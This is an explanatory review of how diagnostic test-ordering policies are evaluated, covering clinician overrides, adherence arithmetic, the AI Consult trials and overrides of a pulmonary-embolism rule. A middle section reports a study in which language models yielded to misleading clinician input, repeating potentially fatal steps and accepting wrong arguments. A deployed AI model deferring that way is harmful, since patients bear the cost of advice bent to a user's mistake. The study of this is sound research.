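All of these methods can waste a lot of data if they use only patients whose doctors did exactly what the policy would do. Von Kleist and colleagues' main contribution is a method that uses every patient who had at least the tests the policy would order. Suppose a past patient had a troponin test, an electrocardiogram and a CT scan, and the new policy would order only the troponin test. The evaluation can hide the other two results from the policy. The weight then depends on the chance that such a patient had at least the troponin test. This is larger than the chance that the patient had only that test, so the weights are smaller and more stable. The method assumes no direct effect and no unobserved confounding, and it has no advantage for a policy that orders every test.

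Researchers often take shortcuts instead, such as replacing each missing test result with the average. Another shortcut, called blocking, marks a missing test as unavailable, so the policy chooses something else. LA-CDM was trained this way. Von Kleist and colleagues showed that both shortcuts give biased estimates. With blocking, the estimate partly reflects choices the policy would not have made if every test had been available.

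### How well the estimates work

Von Kleist and colleagues tested the estimators on synthetic data with some results removed, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. When all the assumptions held, the corrected estimators came close. Filling gaps with averages, blocking, and using only patients with complete records still gave wrong estimates, even with 40,000 records. The doubly robust estimator remained accurate when they deliberately misspecified either one of its two parts.

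Von Kleist and colleagues then violated the assumptions one at a time. When only about 7 records in 100,000 were complete, every weighting method failed for a policy that orders all tests. When tests affected the patients, most estimators were badly wrong, and only standard weighting, which doesn't assume that testing has no effect, stayed close to the truth. Hidden reasons for testing caused surprisingly little error in the new weighting method, but they warn that the error may be larger with real data. It depends on how strongly the hidden reason affects both testing and disease, and an experiment can measure it only for the strength its designers chose.

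*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on findings that stay the same during the work-up, also used two real datasets, one on credit and one on income. The estimates were again close to the truth, but the researchers had created the gaps in the data themselves and fitted the same kind of model that had created them. Nobody can do this with a hospital's records, because nobody knows the exact rule by which its doctors chose tests. Von Kleist and colleagues also point out that medical records often fail the positivity requirement because professionals tend to follow similar paths. A policy that recommends something new therefore has few records to evaluate it with, although evaluation would be more useful there than for a policy that copies the doctors and has little to offer.

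In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026) studied another effect of rarely ordered tests. They used models trained on a great many tables, which can predict a diagnosis from a new table without further training. They scored each policy by how much its tests reduce entropy, minus the tests' costs. In their example, doctors studying Alzheimer's disease take spinal fluid mostly from high-risk patients. Because the model has few such results to learn from, its predictions from them are uncertain, and the test looks less informative than it is.

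Suppose the model has so few records of patients with a certain spinal-fluid result that it gives equal probability to two disease rates for such patients, 90% and 50%. The average rate is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. But the entropy is 0.47 bits if the true rate is 90% and 1 bit if it is 50%, an average of 0.73 bits. The difference of 0.15 bits comes from the shortage of records, not from any weakness of the test. Kobayashi and colleagues remove this part before comparing policies.

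On synthetic data, the correction reduced the bias and made it easier to tell which of two policies was better, especially when many results were missing. On real intensive-care records of sepsis, it also reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking of policies. The researchers think the corrections were too imprecise to change the order. Some of the uncertainty may also be worth keeping, because the corrected score describes what someone who knew the true frequencies would learn from a test, while a system that learned from the same few records would have to interpret the result without knowing them. The corrected score also ignores harm, as does any score based on entropy.

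### Adding the overrides

These evaluations have so far assumed that the policy's recommendations are always followed. Von Kleist and colleagues state this in both papers, and the companion paper lists "no non-compliance" among its assumptions. Their examples are patients who refuse a test or miss an appointment, but a clinician who overrules the policy also breaks the assumption. The estimate therefore describes how the policy would perform if nobody ever overruled it.

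Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, offer a simple way to include overrides. They treat what happens to patients as a mixture:

effective policy = θ × system's policy + (1 − θ) × clinicians' usual practice

The adherence level θ is the share of recommendations that clinicians follow. It ranges from 0, where care stays as it was without the system, to 1, where clinicians follow every recommendation.

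Researchers can evaluate such a mixture on past records with the same estimators, because the records also show the clinicians' usual practice. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose clinicians followed a random 80% of the recommendations to test and otherwise did what they had always done. They would test 270 of the suspicious patients and 570 of the others. They would find about 65 of the 74 cases, according to the reweighted figures, and the yield would be 7.8% instead of 7.4%.

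In von Kleist and colleagues' framework, the policy under evaluation may depend only on recorded findings. Clinicians who skip the test for patients who look well, rather than at random, are using information that the records lack, so the calculation can't include the benefit of their judgement. Past records also show only how often clinicians would have disagreed with the system before seeing its advice, and some would have changed their minds after seeing it.

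An override also affects every later step. Suppose clinicians usually order a heart scan at once for a certain kind of chest pain, which leads to the right decision for 95% of patients. A system instead recommends measuring troponin on arrival and again three hours later, which leads to the right decision for 98%. Clinicians who override the second recommendation send the patient home after one measurement, which is the right decision for only 60%. If clinicians follow 80% of recommendations at each step, 20% of patients get the scan, 64% get both measurements and 16% get only the first. The share of right decisions is then 0.20 × 95% + 0.64 × 98% + 0.16 × 60%, or 91.3%, which is lower than either the clinicians or the system would achieve alone.

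Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when clinicians overrule some of a system's recommendations, the resulting mixture of the two policies can do worse than either policy alone. They prove that this can happen even when overrides are rare, and that there is no limit to how much worse the mixture can be. They also give examples in which it does better than either policy. Results for the system alone and the clinicians alone therefore don't set a lower or upper limit on how well they will do together.

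### When do overrides help?

Real overrides are not random, and clinicians will presumably reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Whether that is enough depends on how often they override each kind and how often their alternative is adequate. In an invented single-step example, the system's recommendation is right 80% of the time. Clinicians override 20% of the right recommendations, and their alternative is adequate in 30% of those cases. They override 60% of the wrong ones, and their alternative is adequate in 50% of those cases.

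| Recommendation | Clinician | Share of all cases | Adequate next step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 64% | always | 64.0% |
| Right | Overrides | 16% | 30% of the time | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Follows | 8% | never | 0% |
| Wrong | Overrides | 12% | 50% of the time | 6.0% |

Together, the clinicians and the system choose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the system alone. These clinicians are three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but right recommendations are four times as common. Overriding right recommendations loses 11.2 percentage points, and overriding wrong ones gains back only 6.

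In general, let p be the share of recommendations that are right. Let r and u be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that clinicians override, and let s and t be the chances that their substitutes are adequate in each case. The share of adequate next steps is then

p × [1 − r × (1 − s)] + (1 − p) × u × t

Without overrides, it would be p. Overrides therefore help only if

(1 − p) × u × t > p × r × (1 − s)

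The two sides of the inequality are the gain from clinicians correcting wrong recommendations (left) and the loss from their rejecting right ones (right). With the other figures unchanged, overrides would help if clinicians rejected fewer than 10.7% of the right recommendations instead of 20%.

The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. The next table keeps the clinicians' behaviour the same and changes only the system's accuracy.

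| System alone | With these clinicians' overrides | How many times likelier clinicians must be to override a wrong recommendation than a right one for overrides to help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.6% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 69.2% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 80.4% | 12.6 |

The calculation counts every mistake equally, so it may undervalue clinicians' overrides. If the mistakes they prevent are on average more than 1.9 times as harmful as those they cause, their overrides do more good than harm even with an 80% accurate system. For example, insisting on a sputum test for possible tuberculosis may prevent enough harm to offset several unnecessary blood tests.

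A hospital can't tell whether overrides help from its overall override rate, the figure it can most easily measure. In the example, the rate is 28%. Clinicians who overrode every wrong recommendation and 10% of the right ones would have the same rate, but 84.4% of next steps would be adequate. The rate would also be 28% if they overrode 35% of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones, but only 60.4% of next steps would be adequate. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge the recommendations and the clinicians' substitutes separately.

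Clinicians can improve on even the best possible system if they have information it lacks. In an example from Della Penna (2026), *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, two treatments are each right for half of the patients, and only the clinician can see which one a patient needs. A system that chose the treatment itself would be right half the time, however long it learned, while one that recommended using clinical judgement would be right every time.

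Della Penna distinguishes a policy's value as advice, with overrides included, from its value if clinicians had to obey it. The two values are equal when clinicians follow every recommendation, but otherwise policies can rank differently on each. The first value is the relevant one for a hospital that leaves the decision to its clinicians. Information that only the clinician has is the best reason to allow overrides, but it also violates the assumption of no unobserved confounding, so past records are least reliable where overrides are most likely to be useful.

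Some evidence on how overrides affect results comes from outside medicine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.8%. But their overrides increased profitability for newer products with growing sales, for which the tool had little past data.

### Policies that expect to be overruled

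If designers know that clinicians will follow only some of the advice, they can account for that in the policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method looks for the recommendations that work best when mixed with usual practice, which are not always the ones that would work best if clinicians always followed them. In the chest pain example, the two troponin measurements are better than the scan if clinicians order both. But with 80% adherence, recommending the measurements leads to the right decision for 91.3% of patients, compared with 95% for recommending the scan. Recommending the measurements is better only if clinicians order the second one more than about 92% of the time.

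A policy of this kind should never do worse than the clinicians' usual practice, because it can always recommend that practice. This guarantee depends on knowing the usual practice and the adherence level. The adherence estimate need not be exact, because the best recommendation changes only at certain thresholds. In the example, the best recommendation is the same at 60% and 85% adherence. Near the 92% threshold, a wrong estimate could lead to the wrong recommendation, but the two options are almost equally good there.

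Other researchers have extended the idea. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) applies it to a system that learns by trial and error while a human keeps final responsibility. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) drops the assumption that people either follow the advice or do what they usually do. It gives a probability to every action a person might take in response to a recommendation, so it can represent a driver who accelerates less than advised. In a clinic, this could describe a physician who orders a cheaper version of the recommended scan. The paper's examples are driving, heating and irrigation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's evidence consists of proofs and simulations. It is unknown how well such policies would work with clinicians choosing diagnostic questions.

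A system that accounts for likely overrides may recommend a scan even when its own calculation favours two blood tests. A careful clinician who would have ordered both tests then gets worse advice because of what colleagues tend to do. The recommendation is also harder to interpret, because clinicians can no longer tell from it which test the system rates best. Estimating adherence separately for each clinician would reduce the first problem but not the second. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides to correct the recommendations, so that clinicians have less reason to reject them.

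### When the clinician changes the system's mind

The mixture formula assumes that the system's policy stays the same whatever the clinician says. That assumption holds for a program like Gorry's, which accepts only findings as input. But a clinician can tell a language model why a recommendation seems wrong, and the explanation may influence all its later recommendations.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested eight language models in 21 versions that differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. These were general models that proposed diagnoses and next steps when asked, not policies trained to choose the order of questions. Each model was first given the case alone, then the same case with a clinician's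 list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

Despite that instruction, the models' answers became more like the expert clinician's. When the models worked alone, 20.3% of their answers shared at least three next steps with the expert's list. After they had seen the list, 53.8% did. The expert's list of diagnoses always included the correct one, and seeing it made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis in their own lists. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain probably came from the models repeating the expert's list.

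They also wrote misleading lists, which left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. These lists made the models 5.4 points less likely on average to include the correct diagnosis. The effect ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model. Clinicians had rated some of the misleading steps as potentially fatal, and on average the models repeated 32% of these at least once in 20 attempts.

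In a further test, the researchers argued with the models about the diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted 100% of the correct arguments and 97% of the wrong ones. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6 to 7% of the time, but they also accepted only 26 to 28% of correct arguments. A model that is hard to mislead may therefore also be hard to correct. The researchers invented the misleading clinicians, and newer models may respond differently. Still, the large differences between models suggest that each one needs its own test.

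Two simple measures helped. Keeping only the next steps that a model gave in more than half of its 20 attempts reduced repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps. In three models, adding a statement that the clinician was unsure restored most or all of the lost accuracy without reducing the benefit of expert advice. Adding this statement was less reliable at stopping the most dangerous suggestions.

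This makes it harder to predict how a system and its users will do together. If a clinician rejects a correct recommendation and explains why, a compliant model may give up its correct hypothesis and ask later questions based on the clinician's mistake. The clinician will then have less reason to override those questions, so adherence will rise while the advice gets worse, which a fixed θ cannot represent.

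Steering may also affect evaluations that use past records. Doctors often write in clinical notes what they suspect and plan to do. If a doctor wrote "probably appendicitis, will order CT", a language model that recommends a CT scan may only be repeating the note, but its recommendation would be scored as a good choice. Researchers could remove such remarks before the test, but the model would then lack the doctor's opinions, which it will often have in practice, and the evaluation would not show how it responds to them.

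## How often do clinicians overrule advice about questions and tests, and are they right?

Whether overrides help depends on how often clinicians reject correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. No published study appears to report either rate for a learned policy that chooses successive questions or tests for real patients. The available evidence comes from systems that only partly resemble one.

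ACTMED chooses the next test, but Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked people only to judge its choices on simulated cases. In *SmartAlert*, Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) tested a machine-learning model on hospital patients, but it only advises against repeating one common blood test. AI Consult, the tool in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, flags steps that look missing or wrong in the clinician's notes but does not put questions in order. The most direct counts of how often clinicians override test advice come from studies of a fixed rule for deciding who needs a scan for a blood clot in the lung.

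### Learned systems that recommend or discourage tests

ACTMED's five evaluators were three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students. They all reviewed the same 30 simulated work-ups, so their 450 judgements cover only 90 different decisions. Some evaluators pointed out that practice can depart from ACTMED's reasoning because a protocol may prescribe a particular test, such as a PCR test for COVID-19, and hospitals routinely run some screening tests that seldom find anything. A clinician who overrides ACTMED to follow a protocol isn't necessarily rejecting ACTMED's reasoning about the patient.

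*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) tested a learned system that suggests orders to physicians. The 43 physicians worked on simulated cases and used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where they were available, according to a summary by Stanford Health Care. The suggestions also fit physicians' needs better than the results of a manual search. The 98% figure seems to count any use of the suggestions, so it doesn't show how many the physicians passed over. It may also include physicians who had already decided on a test and clicked on the suggestion just to save typing.

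A randomised pilot of SmartAlert provides better evidence because the clinicians were treating real patients. SmartAlert advises clinicians to stop ordering repeated complete blood counts when it predicts that the patient's next result will be stable. Liang and colleagues tested it across 9,270 admissions in eight units of two hospitals. In the 52 hours after the alert, patients had an average of 1.54 counts if the clinician saw it and 1.82 if the software only logged it, a 15% reduction. The researchers found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they tracked.

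Early in the roll-out, 47% of patients whose clinicians saw the alert had another blood count within 28 hours, compared with 66% of those whose clinicians did not see it. If the alert never prompted an extra test, clinicians overruled it for about seven in ten of the patients they would have retested without it. They most often cited medical necessity, and some mentioned an upcoming procedure or a drug that affects blood counts. The model's predictions of a stable result were right 87% of the time, so some of the repeat tests revealed a change. The figures don't show how well clinicians identified the patients whose counts would change.

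### AI Consult and its alerts

AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the record while the clinician fills it in. It returns a green, yellow or red signal, along with a reason and an action to consider. Only red signals require the clinician's acknowledgement.

Penda's staff found that clinicians' response to the advice depended partly on when it arrived. In an early design, AI Consult ran only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was uncomfortable. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so the advice came too late to help.

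Too many alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to them. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, producing a series of pop-ups. Red alerts also appeared too often for missing parts of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts were not unreasonable, but that acting on all of them would have required too great a change in how Penda's clinicians recorded histories. Penda therefore loosened the threshold and stopped the tool from prompting clinicians for history they don't routinely collect or tests their clinics don't have.

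Override rates are hard to compare between systems because designers can raise adherence by removing the advice that clinicians reject, even if some of it was good.

### What coaching changed

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts without showing them. This let Korom and colleagues see how often clinicians corrected the same problems without help. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians.

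Penda's main measure of adherence was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last alert in at least one category was still red. At first this share was 35 to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so showing them made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching its clinicians. Colleagues who used the tool well gave weekly feedback, and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and ranking. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. Penda had also fixed a technical problem that delayed the alerts, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

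The left-in-red rate only approximates an override rate, because a visit can end in red whether the clinician rejected the advice or never read it. A clinician can also clear an alert about missing history by adding a sentence to the notes, even if the patient's care doesn't change. The rate varied a lot between clinicians. It fell to zero among the tenth who left the fewest visits in red, but rose again towards the end of the study among the tenth who left the most. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

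### Did the history and the tests improve?

A panel of 108 physicians rated notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, after coaching began, errors in history-taking were 32% less common with AI Consult (about 19% of visits, compared with 28% without it), and errors in investigations were 10% less common (about 31%, compared with 35%). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

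The evidence on investigations is weaker. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, investigation errors were still about 10% less common with the tool, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The reduction also didn't grow with coaching. It was 14% in the first month and 10% afterwards, while the reduction in history errors grew from 17% to 32%. These estimates are uncertain, but it would make sense if coaching had more effect on history, because asking another question takes a few seconds, whereas another test takes time and money.

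Part of the improvement in history-taking may have come from better record-keeping. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, and by the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the extra text may describe questions they would have asked anyway.

Korom and colleagues also checked whether the physicians found more errors in visits that ended with a more serious alert. They included the shadow-mode visits, in which clinicians never saw the alerts.

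| Last alert in the category | Visits with a history error | Visits with an investigation error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% |

A red alert about history was a useful sign that something was wrong, but the colour of an investigation alert made no detectable difference to how likely that was. The investigation result matters here because flagging a missing test is the closest AI Consult comes to recommending the next one. The figure for red investigation alerts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 41%, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Even so, the results give no reason to think that clinicians who left a red alert about tests unresolved were usually wrong.

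### Safety reports after unheeded alerts

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of the seven, the tool had given advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The infant died early in the roll-out, when red alerts did not always appear and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician overrode the advice or never saw it.

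These cases show that ignoring an alert can matter greatly, but not how often it does. Staff file safety reports when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed, so when a clinician ignores a bad alert and the patient recovers, there is usually nothing to report.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of the tool's effect on patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

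The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

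The control group did slightly better on the raw percentages, but the AI Consult group did better on the adjusted ratio. This is probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but 9% of the controls. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

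| Panel's rating of the alert | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected 22% of the good alerts and 40% of the bad ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But good alerts were about 22 times as common as bad ones, so most of the rejected alerts were good. By the override arithmetic, rejecting bad advice less than twice as often as good advice is unlikely to do more good than harm with a tool this accurate, unless following a bad alert was much more harmful than rejecting a good one. The 40% figure is also imprecise, because there were only 42 bad alerts.

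### What "71.6% unjustified" covers

The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions about these alerts to be clinically unjustified. The percentage is of all decisions, including those to follow the advice, so it is not the share of overrides that were wrong.

| What the clinician did | Judged justified | Judged unjustified | Share unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully followed the alert | 180 | 15 | 8% |
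| Partly followed it | 86 | 487 | 85% |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 92% |
| All decisions | 284 | 716 | 71.6% |

In two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed part of the advice. If an alert recommended a blood test and a repeat temperature reading, for example, a clinician who only took the temperature again would count as partly following it. Skipping the blood test may be a serious omission or a sensible choice, depending on the patient. Among outright refusals, 92% were unjustified, which is higher than the overall figure.

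The panel's two sets of judgements may not have been independent. It rated 180 of the fully followed alerts as safe and appropriate, and it judged 180 decisions to follow an alert fully as justified. The reviewers may have first decided whether the advice was good, then judged clinicians by whether they followed it. They also relied on the record, so if a patient had refused the test or could not pay for it, and the clinician did not write this down, a reasonable decision not to follow the alert would look like a mistake.

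These figures also cover every kind of red alert, including those about diagnosis and treatment. The trial doesn't report separately how often clinicians rejected advice to ask another question or order another test.

An earlier review by an overlapping team suggests that some caution about the tool's advice was reasonable. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to request the advice. Physician reviewers judged that the guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of encounters, but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Guidance can apparently follow guidelines overall and still include something dangerous, so clinicians may be right to ignore part of it.

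### Why better care on paper may not show in outcomes

In 2,000 consultations from the trial, the panel gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, but treatment failures did not clearly fall. Both results can be true because most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake.

Korom and colleagues' results imply that AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about one failure per 900 visits. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, or nine fewer failures per 900 visits. The trial would probably have missed an effect of one per 900, even though that effect could be real and worthwhile for a tool that cost about four US cents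 per patient.

The 14-day limit also excludes some of the benefits of a better work-up. A clinician who orders a diabetes test may prevent damage to the patient's eyes or kidneys years later. Patients' recovery depends partly on things that no question can change, such as whether they can afford the medicine. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, which probably left the tool less to improve than it would have had elsewhere.

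Another possibility is that care improved less than the notes did. The software let clinicians copy suggestions into the record, so some of the better-written diagnoses and plans may have been the model's own text. The few testing decisions that the trial measured directly showed no clear improvement. Among patients whom clinicians identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes, 5.1% in the AI Consult group had a diabetes test, compared with 5.8% in the control group. If the tool mainly improved the notes and had little effect on which tests clinicians ordered, there would be little reason to expect healthier patients.

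### When doctors override a fixed rule

Software that gives advice about tests using fixed rules has a longer history than software that learns from data. Roshanov, You and colleagues (2011), in *Can computerized clinical decision support systems improve practitioners' diagnostic test ordering behavior?*, reviewed 35 randomised trials of software that advised clinicians on tests. The software improved test ordering in 18 of the 33 trials with usable results, where improvement usually meant better results on at least half of the main measures. All four systems that explicitly aimed to reduce testing did so. But the trials mostly compared test orders with and without the software, so they don't show whether clinicians were right each time they overruled it.

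Research on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, comes closer. Doctors can find the clot with CT pulmonary angiography, a scan that exposes the patient to radiation and an injected dye. The Wells score helps them decide who needs the scan. For a score of 4 or less, the rule recommends a blood test called D-dimer first. A normal result makes a clot very unlikely, so the doctor can skip the scan.

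Yan, Ip and colleagues (2016), in *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department*, studied what happened when doctors at a Boston hospital overrode software that applied this rule. According to Medical Xpress' *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017), the study covered 2,993 scans. Doctors ordered 563 of them for low-scoring patients who had not had the D-dimer test, and another 26 despite a normal D-dimer result. Overrides therefore accounted for about one scan in five, and in nearly all of them the doctor had skipped the D-dimer test.

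Scans found a clot 4.2% of the time when doctors overrode the rule and 11.2% of the time when they followed it. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers defined the groups. Every override involved a patient with a low score (*CT Pulmonary Angiography Finds more Pulmonary Embolisms*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2017), while the other group included all the patients with high scores, who were more likely to have a clot. Even after adjustment for risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were 51.3% lower after an override, Medical Xpress reports. The rule was therefore good at identifying scans less likely to find a clot.

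The gap was smaller among patients already in hospital. A later study led by Amita Sharma of Massachusetts General Hospital found clots in 18.3% of scans when doctors followed the advice and in 14.2%, about one in seven, when they overrode it, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA*. Even the lower yield is higher than what Yan and colleagues found in the emergency department when doctors followed the rule. If a yield of 4.2% shows that the emergency doctors' overrides were poor decisions, it is hard to say the same of the hospital doctors' overrides.

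Sharma and colleagues also compared the year before the software's introduction with the year after. Use of the scan fell by 7.4%, but overall yield did not change detectably. The difference between followed and overridden advice may therefore mainly show that the software sorted patients by risk, rather than that doctors became better at choosing whom to scan. The researchers doubted that such software could optimise the ordering of expensive scans on its own, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*.

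### What yield cannot show

Yield is the share of scans that find a clot, so it leaves out patients who weren't scanned. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients with a suspected clot, and 100 patients at each hospital have one. The first hospital scans 600 patients and finds 95 clots, a yield of 15.8%. The second scans 300 and finds 75, a yield of 25%. The second hospital has the higher yield even though it missed 25 clots, compared with five at the first.

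The same problem affects Sharma and colleagues' result. If doctors order 7.4% fewer scans and the yield stays the same, they also find 7.4% fewer clots. To find as many clots as before, they would need the yield to rise from, say, 16% to 17.3%. A study of this size could easily fail to detect such a small rise, so the yield alone can't show whether the software removed only unnecessary scans or also caused some missed clots.

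Yield also leaves out overrides in which the doctor decides against a scan that the rule recommends, because there is no scan to count. These overrides are the most likely to leave a clot untreated. To find those clots, researchers would have to follow up the patients who were not scanned.

Overrides that lead to more scans can find more clots while lowering the yield, which is the share of scans that find a clot. In a hypothetical group of 600 patients with low Wells scores, 24 have a clot. D-dimer is raised in 23 of those 24 and in 230 of the other 576.

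| Approach | Scans | Clots found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule: scan only after a raised D-dimer | 253 | 23 | 9.1% |
| Override the rule: scan everyone | 600 | 24 | 4.0% |

The overrides find one more clot but require 347 more scans, which more than halves the yield. Most doctors would probably think one more clot doesn't justify that many scans. The yield alone doesn't show that the extra scans found another clot, and judging whether they were worthwhile requires some estimate of the harm from a scan and from a missed clot.

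### When the reason for an override is not in the record

A doctor may order a scan for good reasons that the rule leaves out. AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* describes a study in which 25 to 37% of scans went against guidelines, depending on the scoring method. The researchers thought many doctors probably preferred their own overall impression of the patient, known as "gestalt". That impression may be only habit, but it can also reflect how ill the patient looks, which may not be in the record.

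*Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* (Medson, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied four rules to the records of 1,566 emergency patients who had the scan at a Swedish hospital. Scans that bypassed a rule had yields of 6 to 13%, compared with 18 to 26% for those that complied. Only 5% of the records mentioned any such rule. Most of these doctors may never have considered the advice, so the study can't show how they would have responded to an on-screen alert.

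The study does show how much the number of apparent overrides can depend on an unrecorded opinion. The Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, but the records often didn't say whether the doctor thought so. Medson and colleagues therefore calculated the score in two ways. When they gave every patient the three points, 404 scans had bypassed the rule. When they gave the points only to patients whose records mentioned a possible clot or one of the rules, the number rose to 826, even though the doctors' decisions were the same.

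Some overrides also had little to do with the likelihood of a clot. Medson and colleagues suggest that doctors may order the scan because it can reveal other causes of the symptoms, because patients insist, or because it is faster. At this hospital, an ordinary chest CT could take up to three hours, but mentioning a possible clot cut the wait to one hour. A doctor in a crowded emergency department might therefore request the clot scan to get a chest scan sooner, which helps that patient but makes others wait longer.

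Of the 1,566 patients, 94 had the scan despite a negative D-dimer result, and three of them had a clot, each in one of the smaller branches of the lung arteries. Doctors had ordered 39 of the 94 scans before the D-dimer result came back, so in those cases they were not overruling it.

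## When do clinicians rely too much on the system's choice of questions?

At Penda Health's clinics, most of the alerts that clinicians rejected were good. The opposite error, following bad advice, is harder to spot when the advice is about questions, because the record doesn't show which questions should have been asked but weren't. Suppose the software has asked the headache patient about light, nausea and earlier attacks. The history fits migraine, so the clinician has no particular reason to notice that nobody asked how quickly the pain came on.

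Asking a useless question because the software recommended it mostly wastes time, but accepting its recommendation to stop investigating can lead a clinician to miss the right diagnosis. Researchers have hardly measured this second kind of over-reliance. Most of the evidence is about how clinicians respond to suggested diagnoses, and it applies only partly to questions.

### What early suggestions do to later questions

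Doctors think of one or a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these first ideas guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) traces this finding to studies from the 1970s and cites evidence that family doctors may miss cancers they don't consider early. Software that chooses the first questions might plausibly influence which diagnoses come to mind, even if it never names a disease, but this research concerns doctors' own first ideas.

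Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested how the timing of diagnostic suggestions affected 297 English general practitioners (GPs). Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients, asking a researcher for any information they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A second group first gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of diseases that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more. The control group had no list. The GPs were right 69% of the time with the early list, 65% with the late one and 63% with none. Only the early-list group did significantly better than the control group.

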